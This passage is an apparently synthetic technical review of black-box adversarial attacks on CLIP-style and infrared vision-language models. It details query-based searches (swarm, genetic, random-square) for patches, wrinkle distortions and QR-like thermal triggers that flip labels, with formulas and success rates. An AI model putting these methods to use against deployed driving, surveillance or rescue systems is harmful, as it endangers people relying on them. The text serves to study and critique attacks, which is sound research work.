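# Black-box adversarial attacks on infrared and CLIP-style vision-language models, and their transfer across tasks

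## How image-text models read infrared images, and what an attacker can observe

An adversarial attack deliberately changes an image so that a model gives a wrong output. Early studies dealt with image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list, while newer ones deal with vision-language models (VLMs), which relate images to text. Some VLMs score how well an image and a sentence match, and others write captions or answer questions about an image. An infrared vision-language model (IR-VLM) is a VLM trained further on infrared or infrared-style images. *QR-Structured Thermal Triggers for Targeted Semantic Attacks on Infrared Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists night-time driving, surveillance, and search and rescue among the likely uses of IR-VLMs, all settings where an ordinary camera may record very little.

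Many of these models build on CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in 2021. An attacker who has a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can calculate its gradients, which measure how the output changes as each pixel changes. A white-box attack uses the weights and gradients of the victim, the model on which researchers test the attack, while a black-box attack uses neither. Papers differ a great deal on what else a black-box attacker can observe.

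### How CLIP chooses a label

A CLIP-style encoder is a pair of neural networks. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), the other turns a sentence into a vector of the same length, and matching images and sentences end up close together. Closeness is measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes training the networks on batches of N = 32,768 image-caption pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched pairs.

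Once trained, the encoder can sort images into categories it was not trained on. The user writes each label as a sentence, such as "A photo of a dog", and the model picks the label whose sentence vector is closest to the image's vector. Users usually write several sentences per label and average their vectors. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, OpenAI's team averaged 80 wordings per label and gained 3.5 percentage points of accuracy over a single wording.

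In symbols, let $f_I$ be the image network, $f_T$ the text network, and $T_c^1,\dots,T_c^K$ the sentences for label $c$. The label's averaged vector and its score for an image $x$ are

$$z_c=\operatorname{norm}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_T(T_c^k)\Big),\qquad S_c(x)=\langle\operatorname{norm}(f_I(x)),\,z_c\rangle ,$$

where norm rescales a vector to length 1, so that the inner product on the right is the cosine. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

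$$p_c=\frac{e^{100\,S_c}}{\sum_j e^{100\,S_j}} .$$

The factor of 100 is a scale that CLIP learns during training. It starts at about 14, and OpenAI capped it at 100 to keep training stable. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) puts 100 directly in the formula. The scaled cosine, before the softmax, is called a logit.

Suppose a model compares an infrared image of a person with three labels. The second column below shows the cosine for each label, and the fourth column shows the cosines after a small change to the image.

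| Label | Cosine, clean image | Probability | Cosine, altered image | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | 0.27 | 95% | 0.255 | 33% |
| dog | 0.24 | 4.7% | 0.262 | 67% |
| car | 0.21 | 0.2% | 0.21 | 0.4% |

On the clean image, the cosine for "person" is 0.03 higher than the cosine for "dog". Multiplied by 100, this difference becomes 3, and $e^3$ is about 20, so "person" receives about twenty times the probability of "dog". The 95% probability for "person" therefore depends on a difference of less than two degrees between the image vector's angles to the two labels. In the altered image, the angle to "dog" shrinks from 76.1 to 74.8 degrees and the angle to "person" grows by about one degree, which flips the label. The "person" cosine falls by only 0.015, so the person is still present in the representation.

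These cosines are made up for illustration, but their size is realistic. *OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) describes two large collections of web images and text filtered with CLIP. One keeps an image and its caption if their cosine reaches 0.28, and the other drops an image if its cosine with the text falls below 0.24. So a pair that counts as a good match may have a cosine of only about 0.3, and a few hundredths can separate the right label from a wrong one.

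The scale affects how confident the output looks but not how the labels rank. An attack that raises the score for "dog" above the score for "person" changes the top label whether the scale is 14 or 100. The label vectors stay the same from image to image, and OpenAI's team computed them once and stored them. An attacker who can alter only the picture can therefore change only the image vector.

### Thermal images, and models adapted to them

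A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit, whereas an ordinary camera records the light they reflect. Brightness in a thermal image therefore depends on temperature and on emissivity, which is how readily a surface emits heat radiation. *T-CLIP* (Qazi, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of lane markings, which are visible in a thermal image because paint and road surface emit differently, although the image doesn't show whether the paint is white or yellow. A printed pattern on a shirt can similarly disappear if the whole shirt is at one temperature. Thermal images mostly preserve outlines and the contrast between warm and cool areas.

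An infrared image has one value per pixel, while a colour photograph has three. Image encoders take three, so *Thermo-VL* (2026), which extends an existing VLM to thermal input, copies the thermal channel into all three. The coloured heat maps in the paper's figures are for human readers and are not fed to the model.

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, suggest that this lack of detail may be a weakness. With little texture available, an encoder may rely on thermal contrast to identify objects, so a local warm or cool shape could change the category it assigns to the entire image. This is a plausible explanation of why attacks might work, but confirming it would require comparing matched visible and thermal images under the same attack.

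Qazi and colleagues tested unadapted CLIP on 2,252 thermal street scenes and found that it ranked the correct caption first for only 0.3% of them. This suggests a problem, although the test is harsh, because captions of similar streets resemble one another and a model could fail it and still tell a person from a dog. They also took the mean cosine between the images and their own captions, 0.3449, as a sign of poor alignment. That mean is weaker evidence. It is above both of the web cut-offs mentioned above (though cosines from different encoders are only roughly comparable), and one form of further training lowered it to 0.3322 while raising the share of images whose correct caption ranked first to 7.0%. Both changes can happen together because the ranking depends on gaps between captions' scores, as it did for "person" and "dog".

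Developers adapt models to such images without retraining them from scratch. They freeze the original weights and train a small addition, usually by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). As *MonoIR-RS* (2026), a study of infrared remote sensing, sets it out, a layer with frozen weight matrix $W$ works after adaptation as if its weights were

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA ,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices, $r$ is their narrow dimension and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the update. That study used $r=32$ and $\alpha=64$. For a layer of 1,024 by 1,024 weights this means training about 65,000 new numbers next to a million frozen ones, or roughly 6%. Infrared collections with captions are small, and Qazi and colleagues prefer LoRA for that reason: retraining every weight on so little data could wipe out what the model learned from ordinary photographs.

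The training signal depends on what the model is for. For a classifier it is contrastive, as in CLIP's original training. Given an image $I$, its caption $c$ and a batch of $B$ captions, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp(\operatorname{sim}(F(I),G(c))/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}\exp(\operatorname{sim}(F(I),G(c_k))/\tau)} ,$$

with $F$ and $G$ the two adapted encoders and sim the cosine. This is the softmax from before, with the batch's captions in place of the labels and $1/\tau$ as the scale, so lowering the loss raises the probability of the true caption. For a model that writes text, training raises the probability of the correct answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

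$$p(a\mid x,q)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p(a_i\mid x,q,a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}) ,$$

where $x$ is the image, $q$ the question and $a_1,\dots,a_L$ the tokens of the answer.

Hu, Dong and colleagues, and Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *InfraPatch*, both adapted their target models this way, using LoRA on frozen models with a contrastive loss for classifiers and next-token training for the rest. They trained on synthetic infrared images that software had generated from ordinary ones. Before any attack, four adapted classifiers in *InfraPatch* got between 132 and 180 of 300 clean infrared-style images right (44% to 60%). *InfraPatch* also concedes that using the same recipe for every model makes it impossible to tell how much of their weakness came from the original training and how much from the adaptation.

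Freezing the base model can help an attacker, because anyone who downloads the public CLIP weights has everything in the adapted model except the low-rank update. The public model is therefore unlikely to be a poor stand-in for the adapted one, but experiments are needed to show how good it is.

### The same encoders inside captioning models

A generative VLM writes captions or answers. The four families that recur in infrared attack studies are LLaVA, OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. Each uses a connecting module to join a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model. The encoder is either OpenAI's CLIP or EVA-CLIP, a separately trained encoder of the same kind. In the encoders' names, "ViT" stands for Vision Transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches, and "/14" means the patches are 14 pixels wide.

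| Generative VLM | Image encoder | How image features reach the language model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | An adapter converts each patch vector into a vector of the kind the language model uses for words |
| OpenFlamingo | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | A resampler condenses the patch vectors; extra layers in the language model draw on the result |
| BLIP-2 | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 or EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14, depending on version | A connecting network, the Q-Former, condenses them to 32 vectors |
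| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | A Q-Former that also receives the user's instruction |

LLaVA has the simplest design. The first version, introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), multiplies the encoder's output by one trained matrix and places the result in the language model's input. Its developers trained the matrix first, then the matrix and the language model together, and kept the encoder frozen throughout. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports 576 patch vectors per image in LLaVA. This matches the input size of 336 by 336 pixels that *Question Aware Vision Transformer for Multimodal Reasoning* (2024) gives for LLaVA-1.5, since patches 14 pixels wide form a 24 by 24 grid. Chen and colleagues list LLaVA-1.6 under the same OpenAI encoder.

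The BLIP models pass on much less image data. In *BLIP-2* (2023), the larger OpenAI encoder produces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the Q-Former reduces these to 32 vectors of 768, less than a tenth as many numbers. *InstructBLIP* (2023) keeps this design but lets the instruction influence what the Q-Former extracts, so the same image can produce different features for different questions.

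Chen and colleagues argue that an attack on CLIP might also affect the text generated by models that share its encoder. If a change to the image disturbs the encoder's internal features, every model built on that encoder starts from disturbed features, and even a capable language model cannot restore information that the encoder failed to pass on.

However, this only means that transfer is possible. CLIP's classifier uses one summary vector per image, while the generative models use the grid of patch vectors. BLIP-2 takes these from the second-last layer because this worked slightly better. A change that turns the summary vector towards "dog" may leave most of the patch vectors almost unchanged. The Q-Former could then drop the disturbance along with the nine tenths of its input that it discards, or it could keep it. Encoders with the same name may also have different weights. Fine-tuning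 BLIP-2 for captioning updates the image encoder, as does any low-rank update inside the encoder of an infrared model. An attack on classification transfers across tasks if it also changes captions or answers without further optimisation, which can only be tested by running the generative models.

### What the attacker can observe

Take the image of the person again, and an attacker who wants the label "dog". Published attacks assume roughly five kinds of access.

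- An attacker with the victim's full weights computes how each pixel affects the "dog" score and changes the pixels accordingly. *InfraPatch* assumes this much, together with knowledge of the prompt and of the steps that prepare an image for the model.
- With only the weights of a surrogate (an open substitute model), the attacker does the same calculation on the surrogate and then tries the finished image on the victim. The victim need not return anything while the attack is in the making.
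- Some systems may expose or log the image vector. The attacker then has no gradients but can measure how far each trial change turns the vector, and with the matching text encoder can work out every label's score as well.
- If the victim returns scores for every class, the attacker can see that a change raised "dog" from 0.240 to 0.245 even though the label is still "person". Probabilities serve almost as well as cosines here, because the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is 100 times the gap between their cosines.
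- If only the final text comes back, the attacker reads "person" after every attempt until one of them tips the ranking. A near miss and a complete failure look the same.

These types of access cannot be neatly ranked from strong to weak. An attacker with only a surrogate model has exact gradients for that model but no feedback from the target, while one who sees only the target's text output gets poor feedback from it. Attackers can also combine the two.

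Papers use "black-box" for several of these situations, and did so well before infrared VLMs existed. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues describe the typical black-box setting at the time, in which the attacker sees the network's complete output for any number of images. They thought this was more access than real services give, and defined three more restrictive settings: a limited number of queries, partial information about the output, and the label alone. Their attack on Google's commercial image-labelling service had to work within such limits. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) also distinguishes attacks that need complete scores from those that need only the top few scores or a label.

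In *SoK*, Suya (2023) surveys black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorts them by how detailed the feedback is, whether the attacker can query the model interactively, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's extra data. Suya also added surrogate models to a baseline attack that had looked weak when the attacker could query the victim, and overturned the claims of the paper that had reported beating it. Comparing two "black-box" attacks without checking what each one observes can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which is stronger.

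The same check applies to the infrared papers. Chen and colleagues call their QR-patterned attack black-box because the attacker has neither weights nor gradients, but their search needs scores for every class. It minimises a quantity that compares the target label's score with the original label's and with the highest score among all the others, so it could not run against a service that returned only one word. Hu, Dong and colleagues describe the setting for their reusable patch more carefully. Their attacker receives the image vector with each query, and they call this setting "representation-visible" and state that it is not an output-only black box.

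Both attacks use gradient-free search, which tries candidate changes and compares their scores without derivatives. Whether an attack is black-box depends on what the attacker can see of the victim model, not on how the attacker searches. An attacker with the full weights can still use gradient-free search, and an attack built from a surrogate model's gradients is still black-box towards a different victim.

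When the victim is a generative VLM, the surrogate can be part of the victim itself. The original LLaVA, for example, contains OpenAI's public image encoder with its weights unchanged. An attacker who computes gradients on that encoder and then shows the image to LLaVA has no access to the language model but does have the victim's image encoder. Calling the encoder a surrogate therefore understates what the attacker knew, and a successful attack is weak evidence that the method would work on victims with unfamiliar encoders.

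### When an attack counts as a success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the specific wrong output the attacker chose. In the worked example, changing the output from "person" to "dog" is a success for an untargeted attack or one with the target "dog", but a failure for one with the target "car".

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of evaluated images on which the attack meets its stated condition. Hu, Dong and colleagues, whose images all show people, write the untargeted version as

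$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_c s_c(x_i')\neq y^{\star}\big] ,$$

where $x_i'$ is the altered image, $s_c$ the logit for label $c$, $y^{\star}$ the correct label, and the bracket contributes 1 when the top label is wrong and 0 otherwise. For a targeted attack the condition becomes $\arg\max_c s_c(x_i')=t$, with $t$ the chosen label. With 80 labels to choose from, as in their experiments, 79 outcomes satisfy the untargeted condition and one satisfies the targeted one. A targeted rate of 35% may thus reflect a stronger attack than an untargeted rate of 60%, and the two do not belong in one ranking.

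Some studies require more than the target label ranking first. *InfraPatch* requires its probability to exceed that of every other label by more than 0.02. The "dog" in the example easily meets this requirement, at 67% against 33%. Generated text needs a separate rule because a caption has no top label. In *InfraPatch*, an attack on captioning succeeds if the caption contains the target word or a listed synonym. An attack on question answering succeeds if the model's answer to whether the target is in the image changes from a clear "no" to a clear "yes".

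An attack's success rate depends on which images are counted as well as on the condition for success. The untargeted formula has no term for the clean image, so an image that the model already mislabelled can count as a success unless researchers remove it first. Chen and colleagues keep only images that the clean model labels correctly, and *InfraPatch* does the same for its classifiers. For OpenAI's CLIP, that left 165 of 300 images. The attack succeeded on 157 of them, so the reported rate is 95%, which measures how often the attack overturns a correct label. The same 157 successes are 52% of all 300 images, which is closer to how often the attack changes a system's output from right to wrong across everything the camera delivers.

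## Query experiments that seek any wrong label

An attacker who can send images to a model and read back a score for every label can find an attack by trial and error. In the example of the infrared person, an untargeted attack only has to wipe out the 0.03 lead of "person", whichever label overtakes it. The quantity to push down is

$$m(x')=S_y(x')-\max_{k\neq y}S_k(x') ,$$

where $x'$ is the altered image and $y$ the true label. The model misreads the image once $m$ drops below zero.

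The attacker describes a pattern by a short list of numbers, such as its position, size, angle and brightness. A program draws the pattern on the image, and the attacker queries the model with the result and computes $m$ from the returned scores. The attacker then tries other numbers and keeps those that lower $m$. Since the search only compares values of $m$, the drawing program can include steps without a useful derivative, such as rounding to whole pixels.

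### Population searches

Three common search methods keep a population of candidates and differ in how they produce new ones. Storn and Price published the first, differential evolution, in 1997, according to *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019). It adds to one candidate a scaled difference between two others:

$$x_i'=x_{r1}+F\,(x_{r2}-x_{r3}) .$$

The new candidate replaces its parent only if it scores better. The steps are large when the candidates lie far apart and shrink as the population gathers around a good solution. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) used this method to change a single pixel, with each candidate change described by five numbers: two coordinates and three colour values. (The paper's printed formula has a plus sign where the standard step has a minus.) With 400 candidates and up to 100 rounds, a search could use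 about 40,000 queries. The attack changed the label of 23% to 35% of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, and 16% of ImageNet photographs. Variants of the search method such as MetaDE tune settings like $F$ automatically.

In particle swarm optimisation, which Kennedy and Eberhart introduced in 1995, each candidate is a particle with a position $x$ and a velocity $v$. It remembers the best position it has visited, $b$, and knows the best position that any particle has visited, $b_\star$. Each round updates

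$$v'=\omega v+c_1\xi_1(b-x)+c_2\xi_2(b_\star-x),\qquad x'=x+v' ,$$

where $\omega$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants and $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1.

Take one parameter, the horizontal position of a patch as a fraction of the image's width, with invented values. A particle is at 0.40 and moving right at 0.05 per round. Its own best position is 0.50 and the swarm's best is 0.80. With $\omega=0.7$, $c_1=c_2=1.5$, $\xi_1=0.2$ and $\xi_2=0.5$, the new velocity is

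$$0.7(0.05)+0.3(0.10)+0.75(0.40)=0.365 ,$$

so the particle moves to 0.765. The attacker draws the patch there and queries the model. Suppose the lead of "person" is now 0.006, compared with 0.018 at the particle's old best and 0.009 at the swarm's. The new position then becomes the best for both, and the other particles start moving towards it.

A genetic algorithm selects good candidates as parents, builds children from parts of two parents (crossover) and changes some of the children's numbers at random (mutation). A child can inherit a good position from one parent and a good angle from the other.

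All three methods work best when there are few numbers to find. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a few hundred candidates can explore almost none of the possible combinations. A genetic search over so many values needs a large population, but each member requires a query. *GenAttack* (2018), a genetic attack on image classifiers, therefore keeps fewer than ten members and searches a smaller space. A pattern with ten or twenty parameters avoids most of the problem, but the search can then find only patterns of the chosen kind, so a failed search doesn't show that the model resists other patterns.

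### Gradient estimation and random squares

An attacker can also use queries to estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker would compute. Ilyas and colleagues did this by adding random noise $u_i$ to the image, subtracting the same noise from it, and comparing the two scores:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(x+\sigma u_i)-P(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i .$$

Here $P$ is the probability of the label the attacker wants and $\sigma$ sets the noise strength. Noise patterns that raise the probability get a positive weight, and their weighted sum points roughly along the gradient. Testing each pixel value separately would take over 150,000 queries for one gradient, whereas this estimate takes $2n$. The targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. When the model returned only its top label, the median rose to 2.7 million.

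Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, did without gradients altogether. Their method changes the colour of a randomly placed square by a small fixed amount and keeps the change if $m$ falls. The squares shrink as the search goes on. In untargeted attacks on three ImageNet models, successful searches took 197, 73 and 31 queries on average. Bandits, an improved form of gradient estimation, took 957, 727 and 394 on the same models. (The figure of 11,550 is for a targeted attack, so it isn't comparable.)

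These results show that an attacker can also search pixel by pixel with few queries if the trial changes are well chosen. On one model, changing squares took 73 queries on average, while changing the same number of scattered pixels took 339. However, the finished noise covers the whole image, so the attacker must control every pixel that reaches the model, whereas a patch alters only one area.

On the model where attacks needed 31 queries on average, the median was one. The striped pattern that began every search was therefore enough by itself for at least half of the successful attacks. A high success rate can come mostly from the kind of pattern, so a study needs a comparison without optimisation to show what its search contributes. A comparison described as "random" may still involve optimisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish random search, which repeatedly improves on its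 best result so far, from random sampling, which draws each candidate independently.

### One patch shape for a visible and an infrared image

Some systems pair an ordinary camera with an infrared one so each can make up for the other's weaknesses. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Visible-Infrared VLMs* whether one patch shape could mislead the models behind both cameras. Their attack, CFGPatch, counts as a success only if both models give a wrong label.

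The patch's shape is a fractal, a figure that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. It starts as a triangle, with smaller triangles added at three levels and curves in place of straight edges. The visible and infrared images receive patches with the same outline in the same place. Both patches are filled with a pattern based on the Fraser spiral, an optical illusion in which circles look like a spiral, in colour for the visible image and in shades of grey for the infrared one. The attack searches for a new patch for each pair of images, unlike the universal patch of Hu, Dong and colleagues, which is the same for every image.

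For each image type, visible or infrared, the loss is

$$\ell=\operatorname{softplus}\Big(S_y-\max_{k\neq y}S_k+\delta\Big) ,$$

where softplus is a smooth function that stays close to zero for negative inputs and grows steadily for positive ones. The margin $\delta$ keeps some pressure on until a wrong label is clearly ahead. The joint loss combines the two:

$$\ell_{\text{joint}}=\max(\ell_{\text{vis}},\ell_{\text{ir}})+0.55\,\min(\ell_{\text{vis}},\ell_{\text{ir}})+\lambda\,|r_{\text{vis}}-r_{\text{ir}}| .$$

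Here $r$ is the best wrong label's lead over the true one, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for unequal progress. Suppose one patch gives losses of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.5 and 0.5. Adding the losses would rate the patches as equal. The first two terms of the joint loss come to 0.955 for the first patch and 0.775 for the second, and the third term usually widens the gap. This suits the success rule, because an attack that fools one model does not succeed if the other still reads its image correctly.

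The search starts where both images have strong edges, then refines that starting point by coarsely testing positions, sizes and angles. A swarm of 20 particles then runs for up to 150 rounds, stopping early once both models are wrong. To find patches that still fool the models after small changes, the researchers score each patch under two random transformations, such as rotation, blur or a change in brightness, and average the loss. The swarm can therefore test up to 3,000 patches per pair, which means scoring about 12,000 images. The attacker needs every label's score from both models.

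The test used 300 photographs in 30 categories from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Software produced an infrared-style version of each photograph, and the researchers adapted the infrared models with low-rank updates. They scored only pairs in which both models were right before the attack. The table gives success rates in percent, and the counts in the last column are calculated from those percentages.

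| Encoder | TOUAP, both images | CFGPatch "Random", both | CFGPatch with swarm, visible | With swarm, infrared | With swarm, both | Pairs fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 25.64 | 54.49 | 69.54 | 84.48 | 67.82 | 118 of 174 |
| OpenCLIP | 36.10 | 65.19 | 80.38 | 92.41 | 77.22 | 122 of 158 |
| Meta-CLIP | 25.27 | 59.14 | 72.58 | 80.65 | 68.28 | 127 of 186 |
| EVA-CLIP | 27.09 | 64.53 | 77.34 | 79.80 | 73.89 | 150 of 203 |

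TOUAP is an earlier patch for paired cameras. Another, Unified Patch, fooled both models on only 8% to 18% of pairs.

The visible image was harder to attack than the infrared image on every encoder. On OpenAI CLIP, the patch fooled the visible model on 121 pairs, and on 118 of these it also fooled the infrared model. If the two outcomes were independent, the joint success rate would be about 59% instead of the observed 68%. Some dependence is expected because the loss rewards joint progress and because both images show the same scene, which may be easy or hard for both models. Across encoders, joint successes make up 39% to 50% of all 300 pairs, including those that one of the models misclassified before the attack.

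For the "Random" column, Chen, Dong and colleagues optimised the same patch by random search instead of by a swarm. The swarm's advantage of 13.3, 12.0, 9.1 and 9.4 percentage points is therefore over another search method. They report no result for an unoptimised CFGPatch, so the total contribution of searching is unknown. They also don't state how many candidates the random search tried. If it tried fewer than 3,000, part of the swarm's advantage may come from more queries.

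For OpenAI CLIP, the two searches also appear to have been scored on different numbers of pairs. The random-search percentages are consistent with 156 pairs (85 successes), and the swarm's with 174. The counts should match because the choice of pairs depends only on the clean images, so something other than the search must have changed between the runs. If the 174 pairs include all 156, the swarm fooled between 100 and 118 of those 156, or 64% to 76%, and would still be 10 to 21 points ahead. The counts match for the other three encoders.

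With random search, CFGPatch already beats TOUAP by 29 to 37 points, which is most of its lead over earlier patches. This is consistent with the earlier patches having been designed to fool object detectors, not models that compare images with text. The patch's design also matters. Removing the spiral filling lowered the joint rate by 10 to 22 points, and using straight edges lowered it by 6 to 17. These figures are less certain than the main ones because seven of the eight reduced rates don't correspond to a whole number of pairs in the main test, which suggests the researchers scored a different set.

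All of these experiments used stored images, and the infrared ones were synthetic. The search set the grey pixel values in the infrared patch, and no experiment tested whether a real surface could produce those greys on a thermal camera while also showing the right colours to an ordinary one.

### Wrinkles in visible images

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, distorted the whole picture instead of covering part of it. Their attack makes a visible-light photograph look as if it were printed on creased cloth or paper. It builds an imaginary surface whose height $z$ is the sum of large, medium and small ripples, which spread from randomly placed centres and fade with distance. The slope of the surface then shifts each point of the image:

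$$\hat u=u+\gamma_u\frac{\partial z}{\partial u},\qquad \hat v=v+\gamma_v\frac{\partial z}{\partial v} ,$$

where $(u,v)$ is a point in the new image, $(\hat u,\hat v)$ is the point in the original from which it takes its colour, and $\gamma_u$ and $\gamma_v$ set the strength of the distortion. A last step varies the brightness with the height of the surface.

A genetic algorithm searches for the strength, number and spacing of the ripples. It tries to make the model wrong while keeping the picture natural, and rates each candidate by

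$$F=\begin{cases}0.7\,S_{\text{adv}}+0.3\,S_{\text{perc}} & \text{if the label is still right,}\\ 1+\eta\,S_{\text{perc}} & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

$S_{\text{adv}}$ rises as the true label's probability falls, and $S_{\text{perc}}$ measures similarity to the original picture. Both lie between 0 and 1, so a candidate that fools the model almost always ranks above one that doesn't, and among those that fool it, the one closest to the original ranks first.

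The population has only eight members, and the search stops after 350 evaluations per image, or about 44 generations. The program draws new ripple positions for each candidate, so children do not inherit them. Part of the search is therefore repeated random sampling, and a lucky placement may contribute as much to an attack's success as a well-chosen strength.

Hu, Sun and colleagues followed the test set-up of *When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier attack that relit 300 COCO photographs with three simulated light sources. That attack searched with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and moves and reshapes it towards the better ones. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a coloured triangle of light with nine parameters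 on the same photographs and encoders, and searched with a genetic algorithm. In each cell of the table, the first number is the model's accuracy in percent and the second is the picture's naturalness, which OpenAI's GPT-4o rated on a four-point scale.

| Images | Most candidates per image | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 97 / 3.65 | 98 / 3.65 | 98 / 3.65 | 93 / 3.65 |
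| Relighting, unoptimised (Liu and colleagues) | – | 71 / 2.56 | 81 / 2.24 | 93 / 2.48 | 67 / 2.33 |
| Relighting, optimised (Liu and colleagues) | 4,000 | 46 / 2.11 | 64 / 2.15 | 84 / 2.17 | 51 / 2.15 |
| Wrinkles, "random" (Hu, Sun and colleagues) | not stated | 52 / 2.71 | 68 / 2.47 | 75 / 2.89 | 53 / 2.64 |
| Wrinkles, "best" (Hu, Sun and colleagues) | 350 | 43 / 2.29 | 58 / 2.39 | 66 / 2.72 | 42 / 2.51 |
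| Light triangle, digital (Zhao and colleagues) | 10,000 | 29 / – | 23 / – | 36 / – | 11 / – |

The optimised wrinkles lowered the four encoders' accuracy by 54, 40, 32 and 51 points. The attack therefore succeeded on at least 56%, 41%, 33% and 55% of the images that each model had classified correctly before the attack. These rates are not comparable with CFGPatch's, which come from a different label list and require two models to fail together. The wrinkles did more damage than optimised relighting on all four encoders, with less than a tenth as many candidates, and GPT-4o rated them as more natural. However, the naturalness scores for relighting are identical to those that Liu and colleagues published a year earlier, so they may come from an older version of GPT-4o. Small differences in naturalness are therefore weak evidence.

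The genetic search's contribution is harder to establish because Hu, Sun and colleagues never define their "random" row. In the study they followed, "random" means unoptimised images. If they kept this meaning, wrinkles with arbitrary settings already caused 72% to 83% of the total fall in accuracy, and the search added only 9 to 11 points. For relighting, the search added 9 to 25 points. If "random" instead means a random search, as it does for CFGPatch, the 9 to 11 points are the difference between two searches, and the effect of unoptimised wrinkles is unknown.

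Another result conflicts with the formula for $F$. The weight of 0.3 applies to similarity, so raising it should make the pictures more natural and the attack weaker. The researchers report the opposite on EVA-CLIP, where a larger weight generally increased the success rate and lowered the naturalness score. They may have swapped the two weights in the program or in the paper. Optimised wrinkles did score lower on naturalness than "random" ones on every encoder, which supports the reported trade-off between strength and naturalness, but it is unclear which weight setting produced it.

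The light triangle had by far the strongest effect, though it also had the largest budget and a different kind of pattern. Zhao and colleagues compared three quantities for the search to minimise, and the choice between two of them affected the results. When the search minimised the true label's probability, accuracy fell to 44%, 40%, 53% and 16%, in the order of the table. When it minimised the logarithm of that probability, accuracy fell further, to 31%, 28%, 39% and 13%. The researchers attribute this to the logarithm staying sensitive when the probability is already small.

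However, their genetic algorithm chooses parents by tournament, which depends only on how the candidates rank, and taking a logarithm doesn't change that ranking. The two searches should therefore have performed equally well, apart from chance, so the differences of 12 to 14 points on three encoders must come from chance or from some other change between the runs. These differences are as large as the gains from the swarm in CFGPatch or from the genetic search over wrinkles. To tell whether those gains are real, researchers would have to repeat each search with several random starts and give every method the same number of queries.

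## Query experiments that seek a chosen label

An attacker who wants the person in the infrared image labelled "dog" must make "dog" score higher than every other label, not only "person". This usually takes far more queries than causing any wrong label. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) attacked one ImageNet classifier with three search methods, first accepting any wrong label and then aiming for a randomly chosen one. The table gives the median number of queries for successful attacks.

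| Search method | Any wrong label | A randomly chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation (Ilyas and colleagues) | 900 | 12,650 |
| Bandits | 286 | 18,642 |
| Block search (Moon and colleagues) | 237 | 5,373 |

Targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen label, took 14 to 65 times as many queries as attacks that aim for any wrong label. These ratios are somewhat too high because the untargeted attacks stopped at 10,000 queries, which left out the hardest images, while the targeted attacks could run to 100,000.

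The difficulty also depends on which label the attacker wants. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) steered two query attacks on an ImageNet classifier towards a random wrong label. Success fell from 43% to 14% for one attack and from 81% to 53% for the other, even though their algorithm stops at any wrong label. Steering towards the label ranked second on the clean image raised success to 79% and 96%. For the infrared person, "dog" starts 0.03 behind "person" and "car" starts 0.06 behind, so "dog" should be the easier target.

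### A faint grid laid out like a QR code

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues presented a targeted query attack on infrared VLMs called QR-Structured Thermal Triggers (QR-STT). It overlays a faint pattern with the layout of the smallest standard QR code, a grid of 21 by 21 cells. A QR code has functional regions, such as the square markers in three of its corners, which help a scanner find and read it. The remaining cells hold the data. QR-STT keeps the functional regions fixed and lets the search choose the other cells:

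$$M_{uv}=M^0_{uv}\ \text{ for fixed cells},\qquad M_{uv}\in\{-1,0,+1\}\ \text{ for editable cells},$$

where $M^0$ is the original QR template and $(u,v)$ is a cell's position in the grid. The three values stand for cold, neutral and hot. A program draws the grid as a pattern of brightness changes and adds it to the image:

$$x'=\operatorname{clip}\big(x+\mathcal W(R(M;h);g),\,0,\,1\big) .$$

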